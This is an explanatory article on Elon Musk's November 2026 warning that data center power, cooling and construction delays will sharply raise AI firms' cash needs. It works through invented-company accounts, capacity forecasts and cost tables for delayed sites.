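# Why delays in bringing AI computing power online raise AI firms' cash needs: Elon Musk's November 2026 warning

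## What Musk wrote and what working capital means

On Saturday, November 21, 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on his social network X that AI companies would run badly short of cash in 2027. He reasoned that companies pay for computing power well before it earns them anything, so an industry-wide delay of even a few months in bringing that power online would require "hundreds of billions of incremental dollars just for working capital". He then asked where that money would come from. *Elon Musk Warns the AI Industry Faces a Massive Cash Crunch* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post in full.

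AI computing power comes from data centers, buildings that hold thousands of AI chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) and the electrical and cooling equipment to run them. AI companies need this hardware before they can train a model or run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference and is mostly what customers pay for. The research firm IDC expects the world to spend $521 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *马斯克最新警告：AI行业明年或面临数千亿美元的资金短缺* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网. Faisal cites Goldman Sachs data that put AI capital spending for the year at close to $1 trillion. The two totals presumably count different things, but both are large enough that a delay of a few months would involve a lot of money.

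### Chollet's argument and the market around it

Musk was replying to a comment about share prices by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a popular open-source deep learning library. Stocks had just had a terrible week. On Friday, November 20, the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 14%. The S&P 500 and the Dow both closed more than 10% below their recent highs, the usual definition of a correction. Investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and whether companies could earn enough from it. On Saturday, Taiwan's financial regulator announced limits on short selling, according to 金融界's *马斯克再发警告：AI公司明年将面临“疯狂现金短缺* (2026).

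Chollet thought the sellers were wrong. Either the AI buildout was over and demand for computing power had peaked, he argued, or this was a rare chance to buy. He plainly believed the second, and gave reasons:

- Spot prices for GPUs (the price of renting one now, without a long contract) were still rising, and capacity was hard to secure.
- Manufacturers had in effect sold all their high-bandwidth memory and DRAM, the two kinds of memory that AI servers need, through 2029. Chollet expected chips and memory to stay scarce into the 2030s.
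- The computing power that goes into training the leading models was doubling about every five months.
- Inference earned margins of 70 to 85%, and each new generation of models opened up new uses.

凤凰网's *马斯克最新警告：人工智能行业明年可能面临严重的资金短缺* (2026) also reports that models were improving more than twice as fast as they had before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

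The price claim has some support elsewhere. 龙's *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌* recounts that the technology investor Gavin Baker, looking back on an earlier AI sell-off in July 2026, said GPU rents had risen by 50 to 60%, when he would have counted even a gentle fall as good news. As an investor in technology, Baker is hardly neutral, but other people can at least check the rents.

The 70 to 85% margin figure comes from Chollet, though Faisal attributes it to Musk. 东方财富网 and 钛媒体's *马斯克：AI行业明年可能面临严重资金短缺* both list it among Chollet's points, and Musk's post contains no margin figure. Faisal's error makes Musk appear to vouch for how profitable inference is, when he neither endorsed nor disputed the number.

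Musk did not dispute that demand was strong. He replied that switching on so much computing equipment, cooling it and keeping it reliable is extremely hard, and that cash would also run short. If anything, Chollet's evidence suggests that Musk's problem is worse. Buyers who expect chips and memory to stay scarce for years will order early and accept delivery whenever the supplier can manage it, even if the building has no electricity yet, to avoid losing their place in the queue. Strong demand can therefore make them pay for equipment earlier without helping them make their first sales any sooner.

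### From order to first bill

A company that buys chips to rent out their computing power goes through roughly these steps, though contracts differ and some steps overlap.

| Step | What happens | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deposit | The buyer orders chips and power equipment and pays part of the price | Leaves |
| 2. Delivery | The servers arrive and the supplier sends an invoice | Usually none yet |
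| 3. Payment | The buyer pays the balance | Leaves, often the largest single sum |
| 4. Installation | Technicians mount the servers in racks and connect the network | Leaves, for labor and parts |
| 5. Power and cooling | A utility or on-site generators supply electricity, and coolant starts to circulate | Leaves, for connection charges and energy |
| 6. Testing | Engineers run the machines at full load and replace parts that fail | Leaves, for energy and staff |
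| 7. Customer acceptance | The customer confirms that the capacity meets the contract | None |
| 8. First bill | The owner charges for the first period of use | Returns, once the customer pays |

The company spends cash at nearly every step and receives it only at the end. The payment-to-revenue gap is the time between paying for the equipment and first earning revenue from it, so it runs from step 3 to the start of paid service after step 7. The customer's money arrives somewhat later. A company that runs its own AI service on its own chips has no outside customer to sign off on the capacity, but it still can't sell anything that depends on the machines until they work.

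Financing can move these dates. Vendor financing delays step 3 because the supplier gives credit or lets the buyer defer payment. A customer prepayment brings some of the cash from step 8 forward, sometimes to before the chips arrive. A lease replaces the single large payment with a series of smaller ones, which may also come due before revenue arrives. 东方财富网 reports that one large batch of Nvidia equipment that SpaceX is financing should be delivered in the first half of 2027, and that lease payments should start at delivery. Those payments would be due even if the chips could not yet be plugged in.

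The effect of a delay on cash also depends on whether it comes before or after the buyer pays for the chips. If the chips arrive three months late, the buyer loses three months of sales but still has most of the purchase price, with only the deposit tied up. If the chips arrive on time but the electricity is three months late, the buyer loses the same three months of sales after paying in full for servers it cannot yet use. Musk's post was about delays after payment, but an announcement that a data center is "delayed" does not distinguish between the two cases.

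Musk's insistence on reliability concerns the same stage. A large training job runs across thousands of chips at once, and a fault in a few can interrupt the rest. A site can therefore have power and full racks some time before a customer is ready to sign.

### What the accounts would show

Five accounting terms describe where the money is during the gap, and a small invented company can illustrate them. The company is a neocloud, which means its main business is buying AI chips and renting out their computing power. It starts the year with $130 million in cash from shareholders and no debt.

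In January it pays $120 million for a small data center, with $90 million going to chips and $30 million to the building, power and cooling. This is **capital spending**, money spent on long-lived assets. Until the site opens, the company records the $120 million on its balance sheet as **construction in progress**, the line for assets it is still building or installing. That includes chips still in crates because the site has no grid connection.

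When the site opens on July 1, the company moves the $120 million out of construction in progress and starts to record **depreciation**, which spreads an asset's cost over the years it is used. If the chips last five years and everything else lasts twenty-five, depreciation comes to $1.6 million a month. Recording depreciation uses no cash, because the company spent the cash in January.

From July the company bills its customer $3 million at the end of each month, and the customer pays a month later. Staff, energy and other running costs take $0.5 million a month all year (in reality they would rise when the machines start). Leaving out tax, the year looks like this, in millions of dollars:

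| | January to June | July to December | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue billed | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Running costs | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Depreciation | 0 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| **Operating profit** | **−3** | **5.4** | **2.4** |
| Cash from operations | −3 | 12 | 9 |
| Capital spending | −120 | 0 | −120 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−123** | **12** | **−111** |

Cash from operations is what customers paid minus what the company spent to run the business. In the second half, it is $15 million from five paid bills minus $3 million of costs; the December bill is still unpaid. **Free cash flow** is cash from operations minus capital spending. The company made a profit of $2.4 million for the year but used up $111 million of cash.

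The company's data center earned nothing in the first six months, but the company reported a loss of only $3 million because depreciation had not begun. Accounting rules also generally let a company add interest on construction loans to the cost of an asset while it is being built, which keeps that expense out of the profit figure too. A delay can therefore seriously reduce a company's cash while barely affecting its reported earnings. Construction in progress and free cash flow are the first figures to check when comparing Musk's warning with company accounts.

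The example also shows why a margin like Chollet's is hard to use without knowing which costs it leaves out. After running costs, the invented company keeps $2.5 million of every $3 million it bills, a margin of 83%. After depreciation, it keeps $0.9 million, or 30%. In the first half of the year it has no revenue, so even a high margin would produce no cash.

### How Musk's "working capital" differs

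In accounting, **working capital** is current assets minus current liabilities. Current assets are cash and whatever a company expects to turn into cash within about a year, such as unpaid customer bills. Current liabilities are what it must pay within about a year. The invented company starts with working capital of $130 million, all of it cash. Paying for the data center cuts this to $10 million, because chips and buildings are long-lived assets and so are not current assets. By December 31 the company has $19 million in cash and a customer owes it $3 million, so its working capital is $22 million.

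If asked how much working capital this business needs, an accountant would point to the unpaid bill and a cushion for wages and electricity, which together come to a few million dollars. The accountant would treat the $120 million as capital spending, which the company would normally expect to fund with shareholders' money or long-term debt.

Musk was using the term more loosely, for the cash a company needs between paying for computing power and earning from it. People in business often use it this way, and the meaning is clear enough, but it blurs two amounts. Suppose the invented company's electricity arrives in October instead of July. The first amount is the $120 million tied up in equipment that earns nothing, which stays in construction in progress for nine months instead of the planned six. The second is the new cash the company must find because of the delay. This is much smaller,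 because the company has already bought the chips. It consists of the customer payments that don't arrive on schedule, plus any extra costs of waiting, such as storage or additional interest. The delay doesn't change the unpaid bill at the end of the year, which is still $3 million.

Musk's word "incremental" suggests he meant the second amount, though the size of his figure may reflect the first more. He included no calculation, so it is hard to be sure.

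### Three claims in one post

News reports mostly treated the post as a single prediction of a cash crisis. It contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The first claim is that delays will happen, whether in grid connections, turbines, cooling systems or construction crews. Musk had made a version of this claim before, when he estimated that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power by 2027. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, the usual unit for the size of very large data centers.) The post only describes what would follow if delays came to a few months, but Musk also said how hard the work is, and he clearly expects delays.

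Whether the total reaches hundreds of billions of dollars depends on how much equipment is late, how late it is, and which of the two amounts above one counts. The post is vague about the length of the delays. "Cumulative" delays across an industry could mean that the average project runs a few months late, or that small slips at each step add up to a few months. Either would be expensive, but the cost falls in proportion if only some sites are late.

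Musk's last claim, which he put as a question, is that the money may be hard to find. He had said in October that nervous lenders could leave neoclouds without financing, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*. However, 东方财富网 cites a Federal Reserve report that put debt issues for advanced computing infrastructure at more than $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. Markets had therefore just supplied a sum of the size Musk was talking about. But most of that lending came before the November sell-off, and lenders may be less willing to finance a data center whose opening has slipped from March to September.

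Any of the three claims can be true without the others. Long delays could cost little if suppliers wait to deliver and bill for the chips until sites are ready. The need for cash could be enormous without causing a crisis if it falls mainly on companies with plenty of cash. And a neocloud with a loan payment due could fail because of a three-month delay at one site, even in a year when the industry as a whole had no trouble raising money.

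## How many chips will wait for power in 2027

On August 29, 2026, almost three months before he wrote about cash, Musk posted that, by a "consensus estimate", about 15 GW of the AI computing equipment made in 2027 could not start running that year. He added that, besides finding power, someone has to build the transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, "(massive) chillers" and complex networking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reproduces the post.

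The industry often measures chips by the power they draw. Musk's AI company xAI advertised its Colossus 2 data center as a 1 GW site, meaning about 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. At that rate, 15 GW would power about 8 million chips.

### The parts of the estimate

A short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, gives the figures behind the total. For North America, at least, capacity means IT capacity, the power a data center can supply to its servers and network equipment, excluding cooling. The last column below is the world figure minus the North American figure.

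| 2027, in GW | World | North America | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | 45–50 | 33–35 | 12–15 |
| New capacity that can run them | 28–40 (central figure 33) | 17–23 (central figure 20) | about 13 |
| Chips left waiting | about 15 | about 14 | close to none |

Subtracting 33 GW of capacity from 47.5 GW, the middle of the chip range, leaves 14.5 GW of chips waiting, a little under a third of the year's output. Nearly all of that is in North America, where about 40% of the new chips could not be run. The total would be only 5 GW if chip output is at the low end of its range and capacity is at the high end, and 22 GW if the reverse is true.

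Musk did not say who made the estimate, and 华尔街见闻 reports only that he cited it. In August, the estimate covered equipment that could not run for any of several reasons, only one of which was electricity. Within days, after speaking to the G20 on September 1, Musk shared a summary by xAI's chatbot Grok that instead described a shortfall of "at least" 15 GW of power (24/7 Wall St., *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027*, 2026).

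Other analysts use the same method, converting chip sales into gigawatts and subtracting the capacity they expect builders to finish. TrendForce's *AI Server Boom Outpaces U.S. Grid Buildout* (2026) finds a similar gap that widens from 2026 to 2028 and is largest in the United States. The energy research group BloombergNEF calculates that chip sales alone would imply 207 GW of new US capacity between 2023 and 2033, and expects builders to fall 63 GW short because of energy constraints. That shortfall is 30%, close to Musk's share, but spread over a decade. So there is some agreement that chip sales will outpace capacity, but no consensus on the 15 GW itself, since one of the best-known forecasters of data center construction thinks capacity may instead exceed what the chips need.

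Musk told the G20 that the gap arises because production of AI chips grows 40 to 50% a year, while power supply outside China grows only 10 to 20%, according to 虎嗅's *马斯克预警AI行业电力缺口* (2026). He presumably meant power for data centers, because total US grid capacity has grown about 2% a year since 2000, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden in Arshad's *A 'mismatch in timing'* (2026). If chip output grows 45% to reach 47.5 GW in 2027, it was about 33 GW in 2026. The central estimate of usable capacity in 2027 is also about 33 GW, which implies that data centers will be about a year behind chip production.

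Taken literally, Musk's sentence would also count chips that are in transit. If a chip normally takes two months to get from the factory to a working rack, about 8 GW of a 47.5 GW year would be in transit on December 31 even with plenty of power. The reported parts of the estimate suggest that it instead compares a year's chips with that year's new capacity. This comparison is a better test of a shortage, but it leaves out chips still waiting from 2026, which would use some of the new capacity, and racks that opened in 2026 and are still empty.

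At 33 GW of new capacity a year, the 14.5 GW backlog would take a little over five months to clear. A chip finished at the end of 2027 would wait about that long for power if capacity kept opening at that rate in 2028, and one finished in spring 2027 would wait much less. This roughly matches the "few months" in Musk's November post.

### What keeps a finished chip idle

A chip needs electricity at the right voltage, cooling, and a network that connects it to other chips. Builders work on most of these at the same time, so the slowest one usually determines the opening date, and the delays don't just add up. Testing is the exception because it can't finish until everything else works.

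**Grid connection.** Before connecting a data center that draws as much power as a city, a utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. The wait has reached 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice" during 25 years when demand barely grew.

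Many developers now plan to generate their own power from gas while they wait for the utility, as BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes. But gas turbines also take years to arrive, and a gas plant needs air permits and a pipeline. Oracle's New Mexico site lacks a pipeline, so Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it in 2029.

**Transformers and switchgear.** Transmission lines carry power at a voltage far too high for servers. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear routes the power and cuts off a section when something fails. Without them, a site can have a signed grid connection but no usable electricity. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that most critical electrical equipment took more than a year to arrive and that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had filled their main production lines three to four years ahead. Large transformers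 can't ship without the tap-changer bushing, a small part with a lead time of three to five years. New factories will be slow to help. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia in September 2025 but does not expect to run it until 2028.

In the meantime, buyers of on-site power systems normally prepay 10 to 15% to hold a place in the queue.

**Cooling.** Racks of AI chips draw at least three times as much power as ordinary server racks, and almost all of it turns into heat. Air can't remove that much heat from a rack, so coolant has to circulate through it, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Chillers, the large refrigeration units outside the building or on its roof, then cool the liquid. A site with half its chillers can run roughly half its chips, or somewhat more in cold weather.

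Musk's own Colossus 2 is the clearest example. He announced in January 2026 that it was running, but the research group Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that it had about 350 megawatts (MW) of cooling, too little to run all 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

**Networking.** The chips in a large training job constantly exchange results. An ordinary data center network mainly carries traffic between servers and the outside world, and it would leave the chips waiting for data much of the time. A cluster therefore needs a second, much faster network among the chips, with many cables and switches. Technicians can install much of it only once the racks are in place, so this work comes near the end of the schedule.

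**Reliability testing.** If each chip runs for five years, on average, between faults, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have a fault about every 26 minutes. Operators limit the damage by saving their work often and restarting from the last saved point, but they still have to show that the cluster can detect a bad chip, work around it and carry on. New hardware also tends to fail more in its first weeks. Testing is hard to schedule because its length depends on how many bad parts turn up.

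Short, late delays probably leave more chips idle than the longest of these waits. A developer that knows it will wait seven years for a grid connection has no reason to order chips in year one. Chips sit idle when a site looks nearly ready but is delayed by a few months after the supplier has shipped them.

The New Jersey data center that the developer DataOne built for the cloud company Nebius shows how this happens. In March 2025 the plan was for 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Late deliveries from a few suppliers delayed the project by two months. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling work inside took much longer. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was nearly ready, but satellite images that month showed chillers for only half of it. By mid-December crews were still installing the second batch, and about 25 MW was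 running. If chips for the full 100 MW had arrived on the original schedule, three-quarters of them would have been idle at New Year. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider this a fast build by industry standards.

### Was half of 2026's capacity late?

The credibility of forecasts for 2027 depends partly on how well similar claims about 2026 have held up. In July, the energy data firm Currence estimated that 30 to 50% of the large data center capacity due in 2026 would probably be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Currence tracks 777 announced sites of more than 50 MW each. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW of capacity at these sites for 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and such sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build.

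Those figures aren't very consistent. If 11 of the 16 GW had not started by July, about 70% should fail to come online within the year. Currence must be assuming that some sites are further along than it can see.

Bloomberg reported in April, using data from Sightline Climate, that 12 GW of data center capacity was expected to open in the United States in 2026 but only 5 GW was under construction. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in SemiAnalysis that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Their main objection, that lists of announced projects include many that were never going to open on time, also applies to Currence's later report. For example, the Texas developer Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in 2026, but some public estimates counted the whole 1.2 GW for that year.

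SemiAnalysis also said that over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for North American sites that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they lease. This is limited evidence that the forecast is accurate, because an inaccurate forecast can also change little over time.

The investment bank Jefferies found 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW due in the United States in 2026, according to The Register. In *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers*, the satellite data firm SynMax expected 14 to 16 GW to open. Both counts suggest that 5 GW is much too low. But if 14 to 16 GW opens out of 21 GW, about a quarter to a third is late, which reaches the bottom of Currence's range. The two sides mostly disagree about what to count as planned. A great deal of the capacity announced for 2026 was late, but much less was late at sites that had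 land, permits and equipment on order.

The second measure matters more for idle chips, because a project that has only been announced has not bought any. According to SemiAnalysis, very large sites had opened in Abilene, Texas, and in Indiana and Georgia by October, many of them on time. But in 2026 Nebius also started slowly, and Oracle's New Mexico site was moved. The full count for the year will not be available before 2027.

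### Forecasts for 2027

SemiAnalysis published the most optimistic forecast in October. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) projects that builders will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity worldwide in 2027, about as much as existed at the end of 2024. It puts the capacity under construction at 60 GW. More than 24 GW at 40 campuses is at an advanced stage and due in 2027. Most of these campuses are over halfway done, with their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. Several hundred other sites are also well advanced.

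They were partly replying to Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter, who had said on the All-In podcast that SemiAnalysis's forecast, then 43 GW, was too high. His hunch was that about 25 GW would be built. That estimate is hard to defend, because it requires either that many of the 40 campuses fail to open within the year despite having their chillers installed, or that almost no other sites open anywhere in the world.

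Satellite counts of US sites give a more cautious estimate. SynMax's *Placing the Bust* found that 39% of the US capacity planned for 2027, about 14 GW, was on land that nobody had begun to clear. SynMax argues that a site that hasn't broken ground by late 2026 can't realistically operate in 2027, which leaves about 22 GW that still could. 虎嗅 reported in September that JPMorgan, also using satellite images, found that more than 60% of projects due in 2027 had not started and another 7% were already late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50 to 60% of projects to take longer than the one or two years that developers allow. JPMorgan and Burke give shares of projects, which may count small and huge sites equally, so their figures can't be converted into gigawatts.

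Goldman Sachs expects US data centers' demand for power to rise from 41 GW in 2026 to 66 GW in 2027. In January, the *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* from the property firm JLL forecast nearly 100 GW of new data centers over the five years to 2030.

| Forecast | What it covers | Added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate Musk cited | World, capacity that can run AI chips within the year | 28–40 GW |
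| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World, new data centers | about 50 GW |
| Gerstner | Presumably the same, since he was answering SemiAnalysis | about 25 GW |
| JLL | World, all data centers, yearly average for 2026–2030 | about 20 GW |
| Estimate Musk cited | North America, IT capacity | 17–23 GW |
| SynMax | US, planned sites where clearing has begun | about 22 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | US, growth in power demand | 25 GW |

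These figures may not be directly comparable. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* measures IT power, as does the North American part of Musk's estimate, but a demand forecast like Goldman's may include cooling. If servers take four-fifths of Goldman's 25 GW, they account for 20 GW, which is Musk's central figure for North America. Definitions can change the totals a lot. Goldman puts US data center demand in 2025 at 31 GW, while S&P Global says the grid supplied 64.4 GW to US data centers that year. S&P's figure includes cooling, lighting and crypto mining, and may also be closer to peak capacity than to average use.

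Even forecasts that cover the same thing may define "added" differently. A data center that opens in December 2027 counts in full toward SemiAnalysis's 50 GW, although its chips may not run until February. If 50 GW opened evenly through the year and every site then slipped by three months, 12.5 GW would move into 2028, partly offset by sites slipping into 2027 from the year before. A delay of about three months would therefore account for most of the gap between SemiAnalysis's forecast and the top of Musk's range. SemiAnalysis says it already allows for delays, and it has predicted several of them early, but it also sells its forecasts to investors and builders who have money at stake in the result.

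Musk also has an interest, because a shortage of electricity elsewhere is good for his business. He told the G20 that Google and Anthropic rent computing power from SpaceX because it built its own power plants. SpaceX plans to add about 13 GW in 2027, nearly as much as the shortfall he warned about. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW of it. In early November, 3.6 GW was under construction, so most of the rest would have to start and finish in under 14 months.

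The North American half of the estimate is better supported than the world total. Goldman's demand forecast and SynMax's clearing data use different methods, and both give about 20 GW. But neither source tests the claim that 33 to 35 GW of chips will arrive there, which the estimate also depends on. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suspect that memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028, and Chollet's point about memory selling out through 2029 supports them. With 50 GW of new data centers and 47.5 GW of chips, the worldwide shortage disappears. Some chips would still wait, because a spare rack in one country is little use to a buyer whose servers are stored in another, but the total would probably be far below 15 GW.

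If chips do become the scarcer input, finished buildings will sit empty until servers arrive, which also wastes money, but much less of it. The invented company in the previous section spent $90 million of its $120 million on chips, so an empty building would have tied up only $30 million, a quarter as much as a full one waiting for electricity.

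## What a three-month delay costs one site and the industry

The invented company's data center cost $120 million. A 1 GW site costs about 375 times as much, but its owner makes the same payments in roughly the same order. Analysts have published enough estimates to approximate those payments.

### What a gigawatt costs and earns

Most recent estimates of the cost of 1 GW are between $44 billion and $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion, with $30 billion for servers and other IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. In June 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion for a site full of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chips, including $32.3 billion for the racks, according to 华尔街见闻. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) use $50 billion in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used the same figure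 in an October talk, according to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026).

Epoch's estimate is per gigawatt of server power, while Bernstein's is per gigawatt for the whole site, of which the racks use only about 78%. Per gigawatt of server power, Bernstein's figure is about $60 billion, so the estimates are further apart than they seem. Costs are also rising. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives Bernstein's estimate for the previous generation of chips as $35 billion. Much of the increase comes from memory. Bernstein expects the price of the high-bandwidth memory in Vera Rubin to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027.

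Rents vary much more than costs. Ontiveros and colleagues assume what they call a conservative price of $3 an hour for each GPU, or about $12 billion a year for 1 GW. They estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion. According to Claw Times, the neocloud IREN has a five-year contract to supply Microsoft from a 200 MW site for about $1.94 billion a year, or $9.7 billion per gigawatt. But Huang used $40 billion a year in his talk, and Ontiveros and colleagues report prices of up to $50 billion for large amounts of capacity available soon.

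Contract length explains most of this range. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Huang's $40 billion matches the price of three- to six-month deals. Contracts of five years or more pay a quarter to just under half as much, or $10 billion to almost $20 billion. Since lenders mostly want a five-year contract, $12 billion is a reasonable starting point for a site built with borrowed money.

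Running costs are small by comparison. Bernstein estimates electricity costs at $1.3 billion a year, assuming a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The bill would be about $0.6 billion with the lower prices and partial use in Epoch AI's 2026 model of a 1 GW site. IREN expects to keep 85% of its Microsoft revenue after running costs. The same share of a $12 billion annual rent would be $10.2 billion. The example below uses a slightly more cautious $9.6 billion, or $0.8 billion a month.

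The assumed interest rate is 8% a year. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that a leading neocloud paid about 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with a strong customer and about 10% on unsecured bonds.

| Assumption for a 1 GW site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips and other IT hardware | $30 billion |
| Building, power equipment, cooling and land | $15 billion |
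| Rent | $12 billion a year |
| Running costs once open | $2.4 billion a year |
| Receipts after running costs | $0.8 billion a month |
| Interest on $45 billion at 8% | $0.3 billion a month |

### One site, month by month

Suppose the owner borrows the full $45 billion and finishes paying for the chips at the end of month 0. It plans two months of installation and testing, so paid service starts at the beginning of month 3. Hyperscalers seem to have needed about two months for Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that they brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the earlier time.

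In the late case, the chips arrive as planned but the electricity comes three months late, so service starts in month 6. In both cases, interest of $0.3 billion a month is due from month 1, and the customer pays in the month it uses the site. The amounts are calculated from the assumptions above, in billions of dollars.

| End of month | Receipts, on time | Owed, on time | Receipts, late | Owed, late | Difference in debt |
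|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45.0 | 0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **45.6** | 0 | 45.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 45.1 | 0 | 45.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 44.6 | 0 | 46.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 44.1 | 0 | **46.5** | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 43.6 | 0.8 | 46.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 43.1 | 0.8 | 45.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 45.0 | 2.4 |

The $45 billion of equipment and buildings earns nothing for three extra months. Peak borrowing (in bold) rises from $45.6 billion to $46.5 billion. The extra $0.9 billion is three more months of interest, which the owner has no income to pay. From month 5 onward, the owner owes $2.4 billion more than if the site had opened on time.

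The $2.4 billion is the missed receipts. Adding the $0.9 billion of interest would count that interest twice, because the owner pays it in those months whether or not the site is open. Since the owner of an open site pays down only $0.5 billion of debt a month, the late owner reaches any given level of debt almost five months later than planned.

The table leaves out the standing costs of an idle site: guards, insurance, a core of technicians and often a minimum charge from the utility. These are probably small for an owner of this size, but they are larger for a neocloud that rents its building. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes a Texas lease at $65 per kilowatt per month, which would come to $65 million a month for 1 GW, or about $0.2 billion over three months.

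With standing costs included, the general formulas are:

- Increase in peak borrowing = months of delay × (monthly interest + monthly standing costs)
- Increase in debt after opening = months of delay × (monthly receipts + monthly standing costs)

Both formulas ignore interest on the extra debt, which would add about $16 million a month to the $2.4 billion.

The owner of a delayed site may recover some of the missed revenue years later. If the customer's five-year contract starts when it accepts the site, the late owner collects its last three monthly payments after an on-time owner's contract has ended. But the on-time owner can rent its old chips to someone else during those months, so the late owner recovers only the difference between the contract price and the rent that five-year-old chips earn by then.

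Chips also lose value while they sit idle, because customers will pay less for them as newer ones come out. This loss doesn't require new cash during the delay. Bernstein spreads the cost of 1 GW over six years, at $7.9 billion a year, so three idle months use up about $2 billion. The loss is greater if chips stay competitive for a shorter time. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

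### When the long-term loan waits for the site

A delay can require much more cash if the owner's long-term loan depends on the site opening. Suppose a lender has promised $30 billion, two-thirds of the total cost, but releases it only when the customer accepts the site. That share is a little less than the 70 to 80% of value that Nishball and colleagues report for loans on GPUs. The amount is no longer unusual for one project, since Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* describes a $30 billion package for a single data center as one of many.

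The supplier must be paid at the end of month 0 and the lender pays out at the end of month 2, so the owner needs $30 billion of bridge funding for two months even if the site is on time. If the site is three months late, the owner needs the same $30 billion for five months. A bridge loan arranged to end in month 2, or in month 3 to be safe, would then come due before the money meant to repay it arrives, and the owner would have to find $30 billion elsewhere.

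The bridge lender will often agree to an extension, since seizing a data center without electricity wouldn't recover its money any sooner. But the lender can ask for a higher rate, and it may refuse if credit has become scarce. A three-month delay could therefore cost the owner $0.9 billion in interest or leave it $30 billion short, depending on when the loan comes due.

### From one site to the industry

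For the whole industry there is a simple way to estimate how much equipment sits idle:

- Extra idle assets = monthly spending × months of delay

If companies spend $1 trillion a year and everything they buy takes three months longer to start earning money, they will have an extra $250 billion tied up at any moment. In the same way, a shop that buys $1,000 of goods a month and takes three months longer to sell them has $3,000 more in unsold stock.

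The $1 trillion figure is about right for 2026, but forecasts for 2027 are much higher. The research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to rise from $957 billion to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.58 trillion for hyperscalers and neoclouds, according to 张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*. This includes $195 billion in data center leases, which work much like borrowing to buy a building but don't appear as capital spending in the cash flow statement. In a November report, the bank put the capital spending of eight companies at $1.641 trillion, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion on AI*.

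The table applies a three-month delay to each of these totals. The last two columns assume that $45 billion buys 1 GW and that the delay causes $2.4 billion in missed receipts per gigawatt.

| Spending in a year | Total | Extra idle assets | Capacity bought | Missed receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure for 2026 | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | 22 GW | $53 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, 2027, without leases | $1,385 billion | $346 billion | 31 GW | $74 billion |
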